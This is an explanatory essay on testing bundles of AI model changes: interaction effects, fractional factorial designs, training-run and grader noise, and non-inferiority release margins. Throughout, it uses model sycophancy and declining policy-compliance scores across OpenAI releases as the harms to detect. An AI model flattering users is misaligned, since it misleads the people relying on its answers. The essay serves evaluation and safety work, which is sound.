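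Ye and colleagues divided users into 1,254 groups by age, sex, location and activity. For two of the changes, they compared the measured joint effect in each group with the sum of the separate effects. The joint effect often differed widely from the sum, and was larger in some groups and smaller in others.

Chance must explain part of this scatter, because two million users spread over 1,254 groups is only about 1,600 per group, before they are divided among the combinations. But interactions are plausible here, since the pages compete for the same person's time. These changes are also more like model updates than a new button colour is, because each altered an algorithm that chooses what users see. Ye and colleagues say that managers usually assume effects add up, and warn that two beneficial changes can do harm together. In *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments*, a paper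 from Amazon Music, Buchholz, Stein and colleagues (2022) give the same warning and add that perfect randomisation does not prevent such harm.

### How LinkedIn estimates a joint effect

A company can sometimes learn the effect of combining changes without planning a combined experiment. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes how LinkedIn estimates the joint effect of tests that separate teams launched independently.

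The main complication is that many users see only one of the changes. A user triggers a test by reaching the part of the product that it affects. For two tests, LinkedIn separates the users who triggered both, only the first, and only the second. Users who triggered neither are left out because launching the changes would not affect them. The estimated effect of launching both is

w₁₁ × (average with both new versions − average with both old versions)
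+ w₁₀ × (average with new version 1 − average with old version 1)
+ w₀₁ × (average with new version 2 − average with old version 2)

The three lines cover users who triggered both tests, only the first, and only the second. Each weight w is that group's share of the total. LinkedIn can also estimate what the second change would add if the first had already launched. To do this, it takes the users who triggered both tests and compares those who got both new versions to those who got only the first. It then combines the result with the ordinary comparison for users who triggered only the second test.

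The method fails if one change affects who triggers the other test. In one pair of notification tests, the new version in the first test raised the share of users who triggered the second from 4% to 21%. The groups contained different kinds of people, so comparing them could be misleading. LinkedIn's software checks for this and flagged about 4% of the analyses that Hosseini reviewed.

In Hosseini's worked case, a product team ran two separate tests on a page that leads users towards a paid subscription. One tested five versions of the text in one element of the page, and the other tested three versions of the layout. Of several million users, 58.5% triggered both tests, 9.1% only the text test and 32.3% only the layout test.

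| Estimate | Change in conversion rate |
|---|---|
| Best text, ordinary result | +36.9% |
| Best layout, ordinary result | +26.2% |
| Best text with the original layout | +62.3% |
| Best layout with the original text | +48.6% |
| Best text and best layout together | +96.0% |

The ordinary results are much lower than the estimates that hold the other test at its original version, because they average over all the versions in the other test. They add up to 63.1%, well short of the joint effect. The simple rule for two even splits does not apply, since each test has more than two versions and many users triggered only one of the tests.

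The team launched the best text with the best layout. Each had won its own ordinary test, so a team that shipped both winners would have made the same choice, although Hosseini writes that separate analyses could not have identified this combination. The joint analysis mainly showed that the gain would be much larger than the ordinary results suggested.

It is harder to say whether the two changes helped or hindered each other. If all the estimates cover the same users, the interaction is 96.0 − 62.3 − 48.6 = −14.9 points. But in a simulation in the same paper, Hosseini averages the effect of a single launch over only the users it reaches. If the worked case does the same and the groups started with similar conversion rates, the text contributes about 42 points across all users and the layout about 44, which would make the interaction roughly +10. LinkedIn also transformed the metric before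 publication to protect confidential information, so even if the sign were clear, it might differ on the original scale.

The choice of users also changes the conclusion of that simulation. One change is worth +3, another is worth +4, and their interaction is −10 among users who get both. These users make up 9% of the population, while 21% trigger only the first test and another 21% trigger only the second. The ordinary results are +1.5 and +2.5, so a company would launch both changes. Hosseini calls launching both the worst choice, with an effect of +2.35 compared with +4 for launching only the second.

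But the +2.35 is an average over 51% of the population, and the +4 is an average over 30%. Per 100 people, launching both changes produces a total gain of 21 × 3 + 21 × 4 − 9 × 3 = 120, the same as launching only the second (30 × 4 = 120). The danger in the example is instead that two positive results hide a loss of 3 for everyone who gets both changes.

LinkedIn has run hundreds of these analyses. Hosseini reviewed about 50 and found that 80% to 85% had changed or informed a decision. Teams request an analysis when they already have a reason to look at an overlap, so these figures don't measure how often changes interact. Hosseini accepts that most interactions are small. In one analysis, though, LinkedIn was testing three machine-learning models at once on almost the same users. The standard reports credited all three equally, while the joint analysis identified one as the main cause of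 the improvement and found a twofold difference in credit.

### Why the gains of shipped changes add up to too much

Even if changes never interact, a company that adds up the measured gains of everything it has shipped will usually overestimate the total. This is because a change is more likely to pass its test if luck inflated its measured gain, an effect known as the winner's curse.

Suppose a company tests 100 changes that each improve a score by 0.5 points. Each test has a standard error of 0.5 points, and the company ships every change with a measured gain of at least 0.98, the usual threshold for significance. About 17 changes pass. Their measured gains average 1.25 points and add up to about 21, but their true gains add up to only 8.5. Someone could easily mistake this shortfall of more than 12 points for a harmful interaction, even though the true effects add up exactly.

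If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected overstatement in the total is the sum, over every change tested, of

σ × φ((c − θ) / σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the test, c is the threshold for shipping, θ is the true effect, and φ is the standard normal density, which is highest at zero. Changes whose true effect is close to the threshold contribute the most, because whether they pass often depends on chance. A change with a true effect far above the threshold would almost always pass anyway.

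Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, a study from Airbnb, address how to estimate this bias in the total effect of launched features. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) cites their work and warns that the bias can be severe, and that running more experiments does not remove it unless each experiment becomes more precise. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, shows that standard estimates can significantly overstate what a product group has achieved, which distorts the allocation of resources between groups.

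A company can avoid most of the bias by measuring the shipped changes again with new data, for example by keeping some users on the old version as a holdout.

### Whether the results apply to model changes

Nobody appears to have measured how often ordinary training changes interact across a large sample. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested hundreds of combinations, but only of a few methods they had selected. A release team might therefore be tempted to assume from Microsoft's finding that its own changes rarely interact.

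Results from website tests may not carry over to AI models, most obviously because training changes all alter the same weights. Two changes to a website often affect different pages or steps of a purchase, whereas many training changes affect the same responses. For example, a new reward signal and a new set of example conversations can both change the tone of nearly every answer, and everyone who uses the new model gets both. Model weights are a shared component, and *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) argues that companies should plan overlapping tests on shared components as a single experiment.

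Conflicts between training changes are also harder to foresee. Microsoft can keep two tests apart when it expects them to clash, as with the red text and the red background, but a conflict between two training data sets is not as obvious.

A website can also combine features while it is running. If each test splits users evenly, a quarter of users have both of any two changes before the company launches either, and the launched product uses the same code that the company tested. Twenty overlapping tests provide data on all 190 pairs of changes without further tests. A developer who wants the same data on 20 training changes has to train a new model for each pair, and the results will include random variation from each training run.

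Microsoft could also look for interactions only in the outcomes its products recorded. OpenAI's launch process did not measure sycophancy in April 2025, so a search like Microsoft's would have missed an interaction that affected only sycophancy.

The best argument for applying Microsoft's result to AI models is that many model changes are small or narrow. A correction to how a model formats dates probably has little effect on a correction to how it cites legal cases. Small changes also tend to have very small interactions. Suppose a model gives sycophantic answers to 5% of prompts, and two changes each add 0.1 to the log-odds. Each change alone raises the rate by about 0.5 percentage points, and the interaction between them is less than 0.05 points. Few tests could detect an interaction that small, and for two changes it would not matter.

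It matters for a bundle of 20 such changes, which would raise the rate from 5% to 28%. The table compares this with what a company would predict by adding up the separate results, assuming every measurement is exact.

| Basis for the prediction | Predicted sycophancy rate with all 20 changes |
|---|---|
| Each change tested alone against the old model | 14.9% |
| Overlapping tests with even splits | About 27% |
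| Actual rate | 28.0% |

The overlapping tests come close because they measure each change among users who already have about half of the others. The separate tests miss 13 points, even though no two changes interact noticeably when added to the old model. Finding few detectable interactions between pairs therefore gives a developer little assurance that many changes tested alone will add up when combined. Overlapping tests would be a better guide, but a full version for 20 training changes would require more than a million models, one for each combination.

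Microsoft's result is more useful for the parts of an update that engineers can switch on and off while the model runs, such as a new button or a line in the system prompt. A company can run ordinary overlapping A/B tests on these parts and check directly for interactions. Their effects can still depend on the model, however. Memory is also easy to switch on and off, and its effect on sycophancy differed greatly between the models researchers tested.

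## Choosing which combinations to build and test

Five changes, each either included or left out, give 32 possible versions of a model, and few developers can afford to train all 32 for one release. A team has to test the version with all five changes, since that is what users will get. If that version does badly, how much the team learns about which change to fix or drop depends on which other versions it tested.

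### Listing the changes and the likely conflicts

Suppose a team has five candidate changes:

- A, a reward signal based on users' ratings
- B, a set of example conversations in a warmer tone
- C, fresher training data
- D, a memory feature
- E, a line in the system prompt asking the model to take more initiative

The team should first list the behaviours each change could affect, including those nobody meant to alter. Changes A, B, D and E could each make the model more agreeable, while C should mostly affect what it knows. The team also needs a test for every behaviour on the list.

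Five changes form ten pairs, and two look riskier than the rest. The first is A and B, which both train the model to be warmer and together could make it too warm. The second is A and D, because A could also teach the model to adapt its answers to the user, which would matter more once D supplies details about the user.

Real interactions are easier to detect if a team chooses the few pairs of changes it most suspects before testing. If it checks ten pairs and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance threshold by the number of checks. The threshold is then 0.5% for ten pairs, but a less strict 2.5% for two. Hosseini recommends concentrating on overlaps of two or three tests, and on the most important versions within them, because the number of combinations grows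 so quickly.

### Fisher's case for testing changes together

In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) disputed the common assumption that a careful experimenter changes one thing at a time. If we ask Nature a single question, he wrote, she "will often refuse to answer until some other topic has been discussed". *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (Speed, 1990) suggests that Fisher was probably replying to a 1926 article by Sir John Russell, who directed the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England and had hired Fisher as a statistician. Russell had advised people planning field trials that "only one question should be asked at a time".

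As Speed notes, Fisher could not yet point to any experiment that had succeeded by following these principles, but the view later prevailed in most applied sciences. The statistician George Box liked to illustrate it with a story about the bearing manufacturer SKF. Engineers there planned eight production runs, four with the standard cage (the part that holds the balls in place) and four with a cheaper one. A colleague showed them how to vary two other features within the same eight runs. The cage made little difference. Changing either of the other two features alone raised the bearing's life from 18 to 21 or 23, but changing both raised it to 106.

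Testing changes together also takes fewer models to reach a given precision. Let σ be the standard deviation of a model's score between training runs. Testing one change at a time compares one model with another, so each estimated effect has a standard error of 1.41σ. In a balanced design with eight models, four contain change A and four do not, and the same holds for each of the other changes. Every comparison therefore uses all eight models, which cuts the standard error to 0.71σ. Matching that precision one change at a time would take 24 models, because the team would have to train the old release and the five single-change models four times each.

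### What six designs reveal

The table compares six ways of testing the five changes, assuming for now that every version needs its own training run.

| Design | Models | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 6 | Each change's effect on the old release | Harm that needs two changes |
| Full bundle with each change left out in turn, plus the old release | 7 | What each change contributes to the bundle | Harm that either of two changes causes alone |
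| Pairwise covering array | 6 | Whether some pair causes an obvious failure | Which pair is responsible, and small harms |
| Quarter fraction | 8 | Each change's average effect, if no changes interact | The difference between an interaction and the effect of a third change |
| Half fraction | 16 | Average effects and all ten pairwise interactions, if larger groups don't interact | Interactions among three or more changes |
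| Full factorial | 32 | Every effect and every interaction | Only what the noise hides |

Testing a bundle by leaving out one change at a time can miss a harmful change if another change in the bundle causes the same harm. Suppose a bundle contains changes A to E, the old release gives sycophantic answers to 5% of prompts and the bundle to 30%, and C, D and E have no effect. If the increase requires both A and B, leaving out either one returns the rate to 5%. If either A or B is enough to cause the full increase, leaving out only one keeps the rate at 30%, so neither appears responsible.

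| Cause of the harm | A alone | B alone | Bundle without A | Bundle without B | Full bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| A or B is enough | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If either A or B is enough to cause the harm, removing only one of them from the bundle won't help because the other is still there. The team would see that the bundle is much worse than the old release, but these removal tests would make every change look harmless. Adding each change to the old release separately would identify both A and B, but it would miss harm that occurs only when both are present.

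The two designs therefore work well together. They need 12 models in total: the old release, five with one change, five with four changes, and the bundle. The team can compare each change's effect on the old release with its effect in the bundle. If A and B are the only changes whose effects differ, they probably interact with each other. However, a change can interact harmfully with one change and helpfully with another, and these interactions would cancel out in the comparison.

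### Fractions and aliasing

A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen part of the full set of combinations. Tschopp explains in *DOE with MATLAB 2* that with five changes, half of the full set is 16 runs and a quarter is 8. Smaller fractions need fewer runs, but some effects become impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing.

To build a quarter fraction, the team can start with the eight combinations of A, B and C, then add D whenever A and B are both in or both out, and E whenever A and C are both in or both out. The eight versions are A, BC, BE, CD, DE, ABD, ACE and ABCDE. Each change appears in four of them, so the design is balanced.

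However, the versions with D are exactly those with both A and B or neither. In the invented example from earlier, a model scored 70 with neither A nor B, 72 with A alone, 71.5 with B alone and 68 with both. If the other changes, including D, have no effect, the versions with D average 69 and those without it average 71.75. D seems to lower the score by 2.75 points, but this difference is half of the interaction between A and B. The team might therefore drop D and ship A and B, which are the changes that conflict.

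Statisticians grade designs by resolution, where a higher number means less harmful aliasing. The quarter fraction has resolution 3. According to the SAS software manual *The FACTEX Procedure*, resolution 3 designs are popular because they handle many factors in few runs, but they "offer no protection against interactions". Resolution 4 designs separate each change's average effect from all pairwise interactions, and resolution 5 designs also separate those interactions from one another.

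A half fraction can have resolution 5, but only if the team picks the right half. *Chapter 6 Fractional factorial designs* works through a 16-run design for five factors in which the interaction between B and C has the same pattern as the one between D and E, so the two can't be estimated separately. The team can avoid this by building every version with an odd number of changes: the five single-change models, the ten models with three changes, and the bundle of all five. Each pairwise interaction is then aliased only with the interaction among the other three changes, which is usually smaller.

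This half suits a release team because the team may already have the five single-change models it includes. If those models came from the same starting model and the same training recipe, only 11 are left to train. But all 16 scores are needed to estimate the overall average, five effects and ten interactions, so none are left to estimate noise. The team has to repeat some of the runs or use a noise estimate from earlier releases.

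### Covering arrays and software faults

A program with 20 settings may also have far more configurations than anyone could test, so software testers often use a covering array, a short list of configurations in which every combination of values for any two settings appears at least once. NIST, the US standards agency, shows that five configurations are enough for four settings with two values each. Five such settings need six configurations. For the five changes, the six could be the old release, BD, CE, ABC, ADE and the full bundle.

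Covering arrays are useful because most software faults depend on few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes a review of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, of which 109 had enough detail to identify the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of these faults. Only three depended on more than two conditions, and the most complex depended on four. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure involved more than six.

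Most of the faults that Kuhn and colleagues discuss came from a single bad value, so a high detection rate for pairwise testing doesn't mean that most faults are interactions. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues give a range of 50% to 97% for the detection rate across studies. On planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, pairwise tests found over 80% of some types of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that pairs are not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance.

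A model developer can learn little from these figures about how often training changes conflict. A fault in ordinary software usually either occurs or doesn't, whereas sycophancy comes in degrees and can build up from several small effects. In the earlier reward example, three signals together reversed a preference that every pair had left intact. A covering array also makes it hard to identify causes. If ABC fails, the cause could be any one of its changes, any pair of them, or all three together. The quarter fraction also covers all pairs, as do resolution 3 designs in general, according to JMP, a maker of statistical software. It requires two more models than the covering array, but it also measures average effects.

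Covering every pair of training changes is also less necessary, because users will get only the bundle. Covering arrays are more useful for settings that vary between users of the same model, such as whether memory is on, whether web search is on, whether the user types or speaks, and whether the plan is free or paid. Those four settings have 16 combinations, and testing the bundle in five well-chosen ones would cover every pair of values from different settings.

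### Why interactions need so much data

Suppose a team measures a score N times in a balanced two-by-two test of A and B, with N/4 measurements for each of the four versions. Each measurement has standard deviation σ. The main effect of A compares the N/2 measurements that include A with the N/2 that do not, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction adds and subtracts the averages of all four versions, each based on only N/4 measurements, so its standard error is

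√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of an interaction estimate is twice as large as that of a main effect estimate. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so detecting an interaction takes four times as much data as detecting a main effect of the same size. Detecting an interaction half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as much.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) treats the factor of 16 as a sensible default. In its example, a change adds 25 points in one setting and 15 in another, so the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. A study with an 80% chance of detecting that main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If the estimated interaction does reach significance, it will on average be more than three times the true size.

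The interactions that a release team should fear most need less extra data to detect. Gelman points out that if a change adds 40 points in one setting and nothing in the other, the interaction is twice the main effect and takes no more data to detect. In the invented example, A had a main effect of −0.75 and an interaction with B of −5.5, so the interaction would be much easier to find than the main effect. A team with a limited budget can therefore find a severe conflict, even though it will miss most mild ones.

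### The training run is the unit that counts

In an A/B test, the sample size is the number of users. For a change to training, it has to be the number of training runs, because two models trained with the same recipe can score differently. A team that trains one model and asks it 10,000 questions learns a lot about that model but still has only one sample of what the recipe produces.

The variance of a model's score is roughly

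(variance between training runs) + (variance between prompts) / (number of prompts)

Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 1 percentage point and the model gives sycophantic answers to 10% of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, sampling adds about 0.95 points of noise, for a total standard deviation of 1.38. With 10,000 prompts the total falls to 1.04, and more prompts cannot bring it below 1.

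The next table shows how many models a team needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that the standard deviation between runs is 1 point and that the team uses enough prompts to make the noise from them negligible.

| Effect to detect | Runs of each of the four versions | Models in total |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 2 points | 2 | 8 |
| Interaction of 2 points | 8 | 32 |
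| Interaction of 1 point | 32 | 128 |

With only one run of each version, the estimated interaction has a standard error of 2 points. The estimate would have to be nearly 4 points to be significant, and the true interaction would have to be about 5.6 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A factorial design reduces the total number of models needed because it uses the same models for every pair. In the full factorial, each pair has eight models for each of its four combinations, so 32 models give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point interaction in any given one of the ten pairs. A Bonferroni correction for all ten lowers that chance to about 50%. The half fraction has four models for each combination, so an interaction must be 2.8 points to have an 80% chance of being detected without the correction.

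Many teams will have more noise than this. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each of two recipes for a 90% chance of detecting a 6.3-point difference between them. Detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 runs of each, and neither number was feasible for them. By the same formula, detecting a 6.3-point interaction would take about 21 runs of each of four versions, or 84 models.

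Noise also depends on what the team measures. In the three runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the models reasoned in Greek every time, but the share of answers that skipped the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score after the same fine-tuning was either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful whatever the seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that scores for cognitive biases varied somewhat more between seeds than scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU, though averaging over seeds revealed stable patterns.

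A team that cares about sycophancy therefore needs to measure how much sycophancy varies between runs, which it may not be able to infer from its experience with accuracy scores. Two or three repeats give only a rough estimate. From three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos could conclude only that the true standard deviation was probably between 2.3 and 27.7 points. A developer that repeats a few runs for every release and pools the results will eventually have a much better estimate.

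### Noise from the grader

Many behavioural tests use a second language model as the grader, and graders are inconsistent too. Saberidokht's account of how Airbnb evaluates its language models, *From weeks to a day*, reports that the same grader's scores drift by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the improvements Airbnb looks for are typically only 1% to 3%. Airbnb also had a model write reference answers for the grader to compare against, and about three-quarters of these changed when the model regenerated them from identical inputs.

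If this drift acts like an independent error of 1 point in every score, the standard deviation in the example above rises from 1 to 1.41 points. The standard error of an interaction measured with one run per version rises from 2 to 2.8 points.

A team can avoid much of this error by grading all the versions together. The interaction formula adds two scores and subtracts two, so a drift that shifts all four equally cancels out. But if the team graded the old release and the single-change models last month and grades the bundle today, the whole shift ends up in the interaction estimate. The team should keep the old models' answers and grade them again alongside the bundle's. Regrading won't cancel a grader's bias towards certain kinds of answers, such as warm ones, because that bias affects some versions more than others.

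Airbnb addressed this by storing every grade and reusing it whenever the same answer came up again. This worked well because more than half of the answers were identical across the models being compared. A chat model's longer answers will rarely match word for word, so storing grades would help less. Reusing grades also makes results repeatable, but it doesn't correct mistaken grades, which stay in the store. Saberidokht recommends checking whether a conclusion holds with a different grader, and would not ship a change based on a difference that reverses.

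### Cheaper substitutes for full training runs

Changes that engineers can switch on and off while the model runs do the most to reduce the number of models a team must build. D and E can be switched this way, so the team can produce all 32 versions from the eight combinations of A, B and C. Switching also reduces noise, because when a team tests one trained model with and without memory, any luck that raised or lowered the model's overall scores cancels out. Statisticians call this a split-plot design. Some noise remains, because two models trained with the same recipe may respond differently to memory, but an interaction between A and D should be easier to detect than one between A and B.

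Adapters are another option that takes little compute. Airbnb fixes individual faults with small adapters that take less than an hour to train on one processor, whereas a large adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model takes days. A team could train one adapter for each of five changes and merge them in all 32 combinations. The results would be less informative than they look because they would come from only five training runs. Every version with change A would contain the same adapter, with the same chance effects from its training.

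Merging can also create conflicts that joint training might avoid, such as the loss of accuracy in the merged Llama models described earlier. A conflict between merged adapters is a reason to test that pair properly, but it does not show that joint training would cause the same problem. Airbnb found that its adapters interact when engineers stack them. Saberidokht advises using a learned method to combine adapters that affect overlapping inputs, and retraining from scratch once too many adapters have accumulated.

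Smaller models and shorter runs are the most tempting substitutes for full-scale tests, but they are also the hardest to trust because there is little evidence that interactions found in them persist at full scale. The three models that Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about models many times larger. When Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, normalising each reward separately improved accuracy less in the larger model than in the smaller one. This was the effect of a single change, but an interaction between changes could also shrink or grow with model size.

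Short runs can miss problems that develop slowly. Verma's search model lost accuracy between steps 500 and 1,000, and the agreeable models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained had barely diverged from their opposites at step 10.

An interaction measured in percentage points may have the opposite sign in a small model from the one it has in a large model. Suppose two changes each add 0.7 to the log-odds of a sycophantic answer in any model. In a large model that gives sycophantic answers 5% of the time before either change, the interaction is +3.4 percentage points. In a small model that starts at 50%, either change alone raises the rate to 66.8% and both together raise it to 80.2%, so the interaction is −3.4 points. A team that relies on small models should compare them with large ones in log-odds, and should test at least one pair of changes at both sizes before trusting the small-model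 results for other pairs.

### A plan for the five changes

The plan below uses 12 training runs. The old release can serve as one of the models, and three more may already exist from the separate tests, provided that all of them share a starting model and a training recipe.

1. Test D and E on the old release, alone and together. Score a sample of the old release's answers with the new reward signal, A, to see whether it favours sycophantic ones. Neither step requires any training.
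2. Train the eight combinations of A, B and C, including the version with none of them.
3. Train the four combinations that contain C a second time, with new random seeds. C is the change least likely to cause trouble, so the team will probably ship it whatever happens to the others.
4. Test every model with D and E on and off, using the memory system and prompts that users will have, and grade all the answers together.
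5. Check the two suspect pairs, A with B and A with D, at the 2.5% threshold. Treat an apparent interaction in any other pair as a reason for another test.

The repeats in step 3 give three runs for each combination of A and B, and an estimate of the noise. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, the interaction between A and B has a standard error of 1.15 points. At the usual 5% level, the team would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point interaction, or a little less because it has to estimate the noise from only four repeated pairs. The 2.5% threshold lowers the chance somewhat further. The team would very probably detect an interaction as large as the −5.5 points in the invented example, but would miss a 2-point interaction more often than not.

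If all five changes needed training, it would be better to use the same 12 runs for the old release, the five single-change models, the bundle, and the bundle with each change left out. This catches both a harm that occurs only when two changes are combined and a harm that either of two changes can cause alone. A team that can do 16 runs and has a noise estimate from earlier releases should instead test every combination with an odd number of changes (a half fraction), which can identify the pair of changes responsible for a harm.

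Some developers can afford only two or three full-size runs. They could carry out the whole plan on a smaller model, then train the bundle at full size with and without the change that looked riskiest. With one run of each, the difference in their scores has a standard error of 1.41 points even at the low noise level assumed here, so only a large difference would justify dropping the change on that evidence alone.

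## Deciding whether to release the combined model

Deciding whether to release a bundle takes less data than working out how its changes interact. The team only has to compare one finished model with the model users have now. Random variation between training runs makes interactions hard to measure, but it matters much less for the release decision, because users will get these particular weights and not an average over possible runs. The team can therefore reduce most of the uncertainty by using more test prompts.

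A sensible order for the decision is:

1. Before seeing any results, write down which behaviours to measure and how much worse each may get.
2. Test the candidate as users will receive it, against the current release and an older one.
3. Resolve any conflict between the measurements and the impressions of people who have used the model.
4. Release it to a small share of users, and expand only if the measurements hold up.
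5. Keep some users on the old version for longer, to measure slower effects.

When a team chooses the highest-scoring of several candidates, chance has probably raised that score a little. The team should test the candidate again on new prompts before applying the release criteria.

### Testing the system that users will get

Pre-release tests should run the candidate with the memory system, system prompt and safety filters it will have after release. Jain and colleagues found that memory alone can change which of two models is more sycophantic.

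The model is also worth testing without its safeguards, as OpenAI does for its published safety results. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the new model gave acceptable answers to 80.6% of difficult prompts about sexual content, compared with 85.7% for its predecessor. OpenAI released it with an additional safeguard meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. Testing only with that safeguard on might have hidden the decline, but a release team also needs to know how often users will see such content, which the 80.6% doesn't show.

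Test prompts should also resemble what people ask. In June 2026, OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the candidate write a new one. Graders then look for new kinds of failure and estimate how common each will be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a study of GPT-5.4 in which the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for categories of behaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release.

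The estimated rates are less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns of "significant biases", because the old model's regenerated answers failed at different rates from its original answers to users. A team can remove some of this bias by having both models regenerate the same answers and comparing the two sets.

Replaying a conversation also keeps the user's messages fixed, so it can't show how a user would respond to several flattering answers in a row. OpenAI has tried to address this by simulating users whose messages depend on the model's answers. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced these tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

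### Comparing with two earlier versions

OpenAI's results for four successive Instant models show how comparing each release only with the one before can hide a slow decline. The scores are the percentage of answers that did not violate OpenAI's policies.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6 |
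| Hate | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 |

In the first row, the latest drop of 3.5 points was not statistically significant. Over all three releases the score fell by 11.4 points, but OpenAI reported significance only for the comparison with GPT-5.3. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so these figures greatly overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use. They still suggest a decline that the latest comparison alone would not have shown.

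The older model has to be a fixed reference whose weights and system prompt never change. OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of its older ones, which it may have updated since launch. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives GPT-5.1 Instant a score of 95.7% on sexual content involving minors, 3.3 points higher than the score in the table. OpenAI does not explain how much of the difference comes from changes to the model rather than the test. A team can avoid this problem by storing the reference model and rerunning it with the current test prompts and grader whenever it tests a candidate.

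Comparing a new model only with an old version can also make it look too good. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 94.5% on OpenAI's test of emotional reliance. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant scored 68.8%, but the October version scored 98.6%. OpenAI needs the August comparison to see the long-term trend and the October comparison to see that the latest update may have made the model worse in this area.

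### Setting a non-inferiority margin

A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss that a test will tolerate. Suppose d is the measured increase in some harmful behaviour, SE is its standard error and M is the margin. The candidate passes at the usual one-sided 5% level if

d + 1.645 × SE < M

The left side is the upper confidence limit, roughly the largest increase consistent with the data. The candidate passes only if the data rule out an increase as large as M.

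Using a non-inferiority margin is stricter than checking that the new model is not significantly worse. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable to its predecessor wherever the difference was not statistically significant, including on hate, where the score had fallen by 7.7 points. If a company only checks for a significant difference, running a smaller test makes it more likely to pass a harmful model, because a small test detects less. With a non-inferiority margin, a smaller test makes it harder for a model to pass.

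The team should base the margin on how much harm the loss would cause. In April 2025, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each asked for advice once a week, a one-percentage-point increase in sycophancy would mean five million more sycophantic answers every week. For rarer and more serious harms, the acceptable margin may be too small for any offline evaluation to confirm, in which case the company has to rely more on safeguards and monitoring.

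### Sharing the tolerance across changes and releases

In this invented example, a company's fixed reference model gives sycophantic answers to 5% of test prompts. Each new release's rate must be less than 2 percentage points above the reference model's and less than 1 point above the previous release's. The company tests each model on 20,000 prompts. Two releases have each added 0.5 points, so the current release is at 6%.

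The company wants to ship the five changes from the previous section. In separate tests, the ratings-based reward signal (A) and the warmer example conversations (B) each added 0.3 points of sycophancy. The fresher data (C) added nothing, the memory feature (D) added 0.2 and the system-prompt line (E) added 0.1. The total of 0.9 points is within the 1-point limit but exceeds the 0.6 points left after the company set aside 0.4 for interactions and measurement error. The company therefore drops B, which it also suspected of conflicting with A, and bundles the other four.

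The bundle scores 6.5%. The table shows what happens if the following release adds another 0.5 points, with upper confidence limits in brackets.

| Release | Sycophancy rate | Points above previous release | Points above reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 0.5 (0.9) | 0.5 (0.9) | Pass |
| Second | 6.0% | 0.5 (0.9) | 1.0 (1.4) | Pass |
| Bundle of A, C, D and E | 6.5% | 0.5 (0.9) | 1.5 (1.9) | Pass |
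| Next release | 7.0% | 0.5 (0.9) | 2.0 (2.4) | Fail |

Every release passes the comparison with its predecessor, but the last one fails against the fixed reference. To pass, it could have scored about 6.6% at most, so the bundle used up nearly all the remaining tolerance. The company should not solve this by choosing a newer reference. If it did so every year, sycophancy could rise by nearly 2 points a year indefinitely.

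The company might instead divide the 1-point limit equally among the five changes and require each team to prove that its change stays within 0.2 points. But at a starting rate of 5%, a change with no effect would need about 147,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing, compared with about 5,900 for a 1-point margin. For changes that require training, variation between training runs could also easily exceed 0.2 points. The separate estimates help the company decide what to put in the bundle, but only a test of the bundle can show whether it stays within the limit.

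A company with 20 behavioural measures also has to avoid rejecting harmless bundles. If a harmless bundle has an 80% chance of passing each measure, and the results are independent, it has about a 1% chance of passing all 20. Using about 17,000 prompts per measure instead of 5,900 would raise the chance of passing all 20 to 90%.

### Finding measures that no change's team would choose

A team that builds a memory feature will naturally test whether the model remembers things, so someone outside the teams should choose the tests for the combined model. That person could draw on the company's own statement of how its models should behave. For example, one test for each principle in OpenAI's Model Spec would have covered sycophancy before the April 2025 update.

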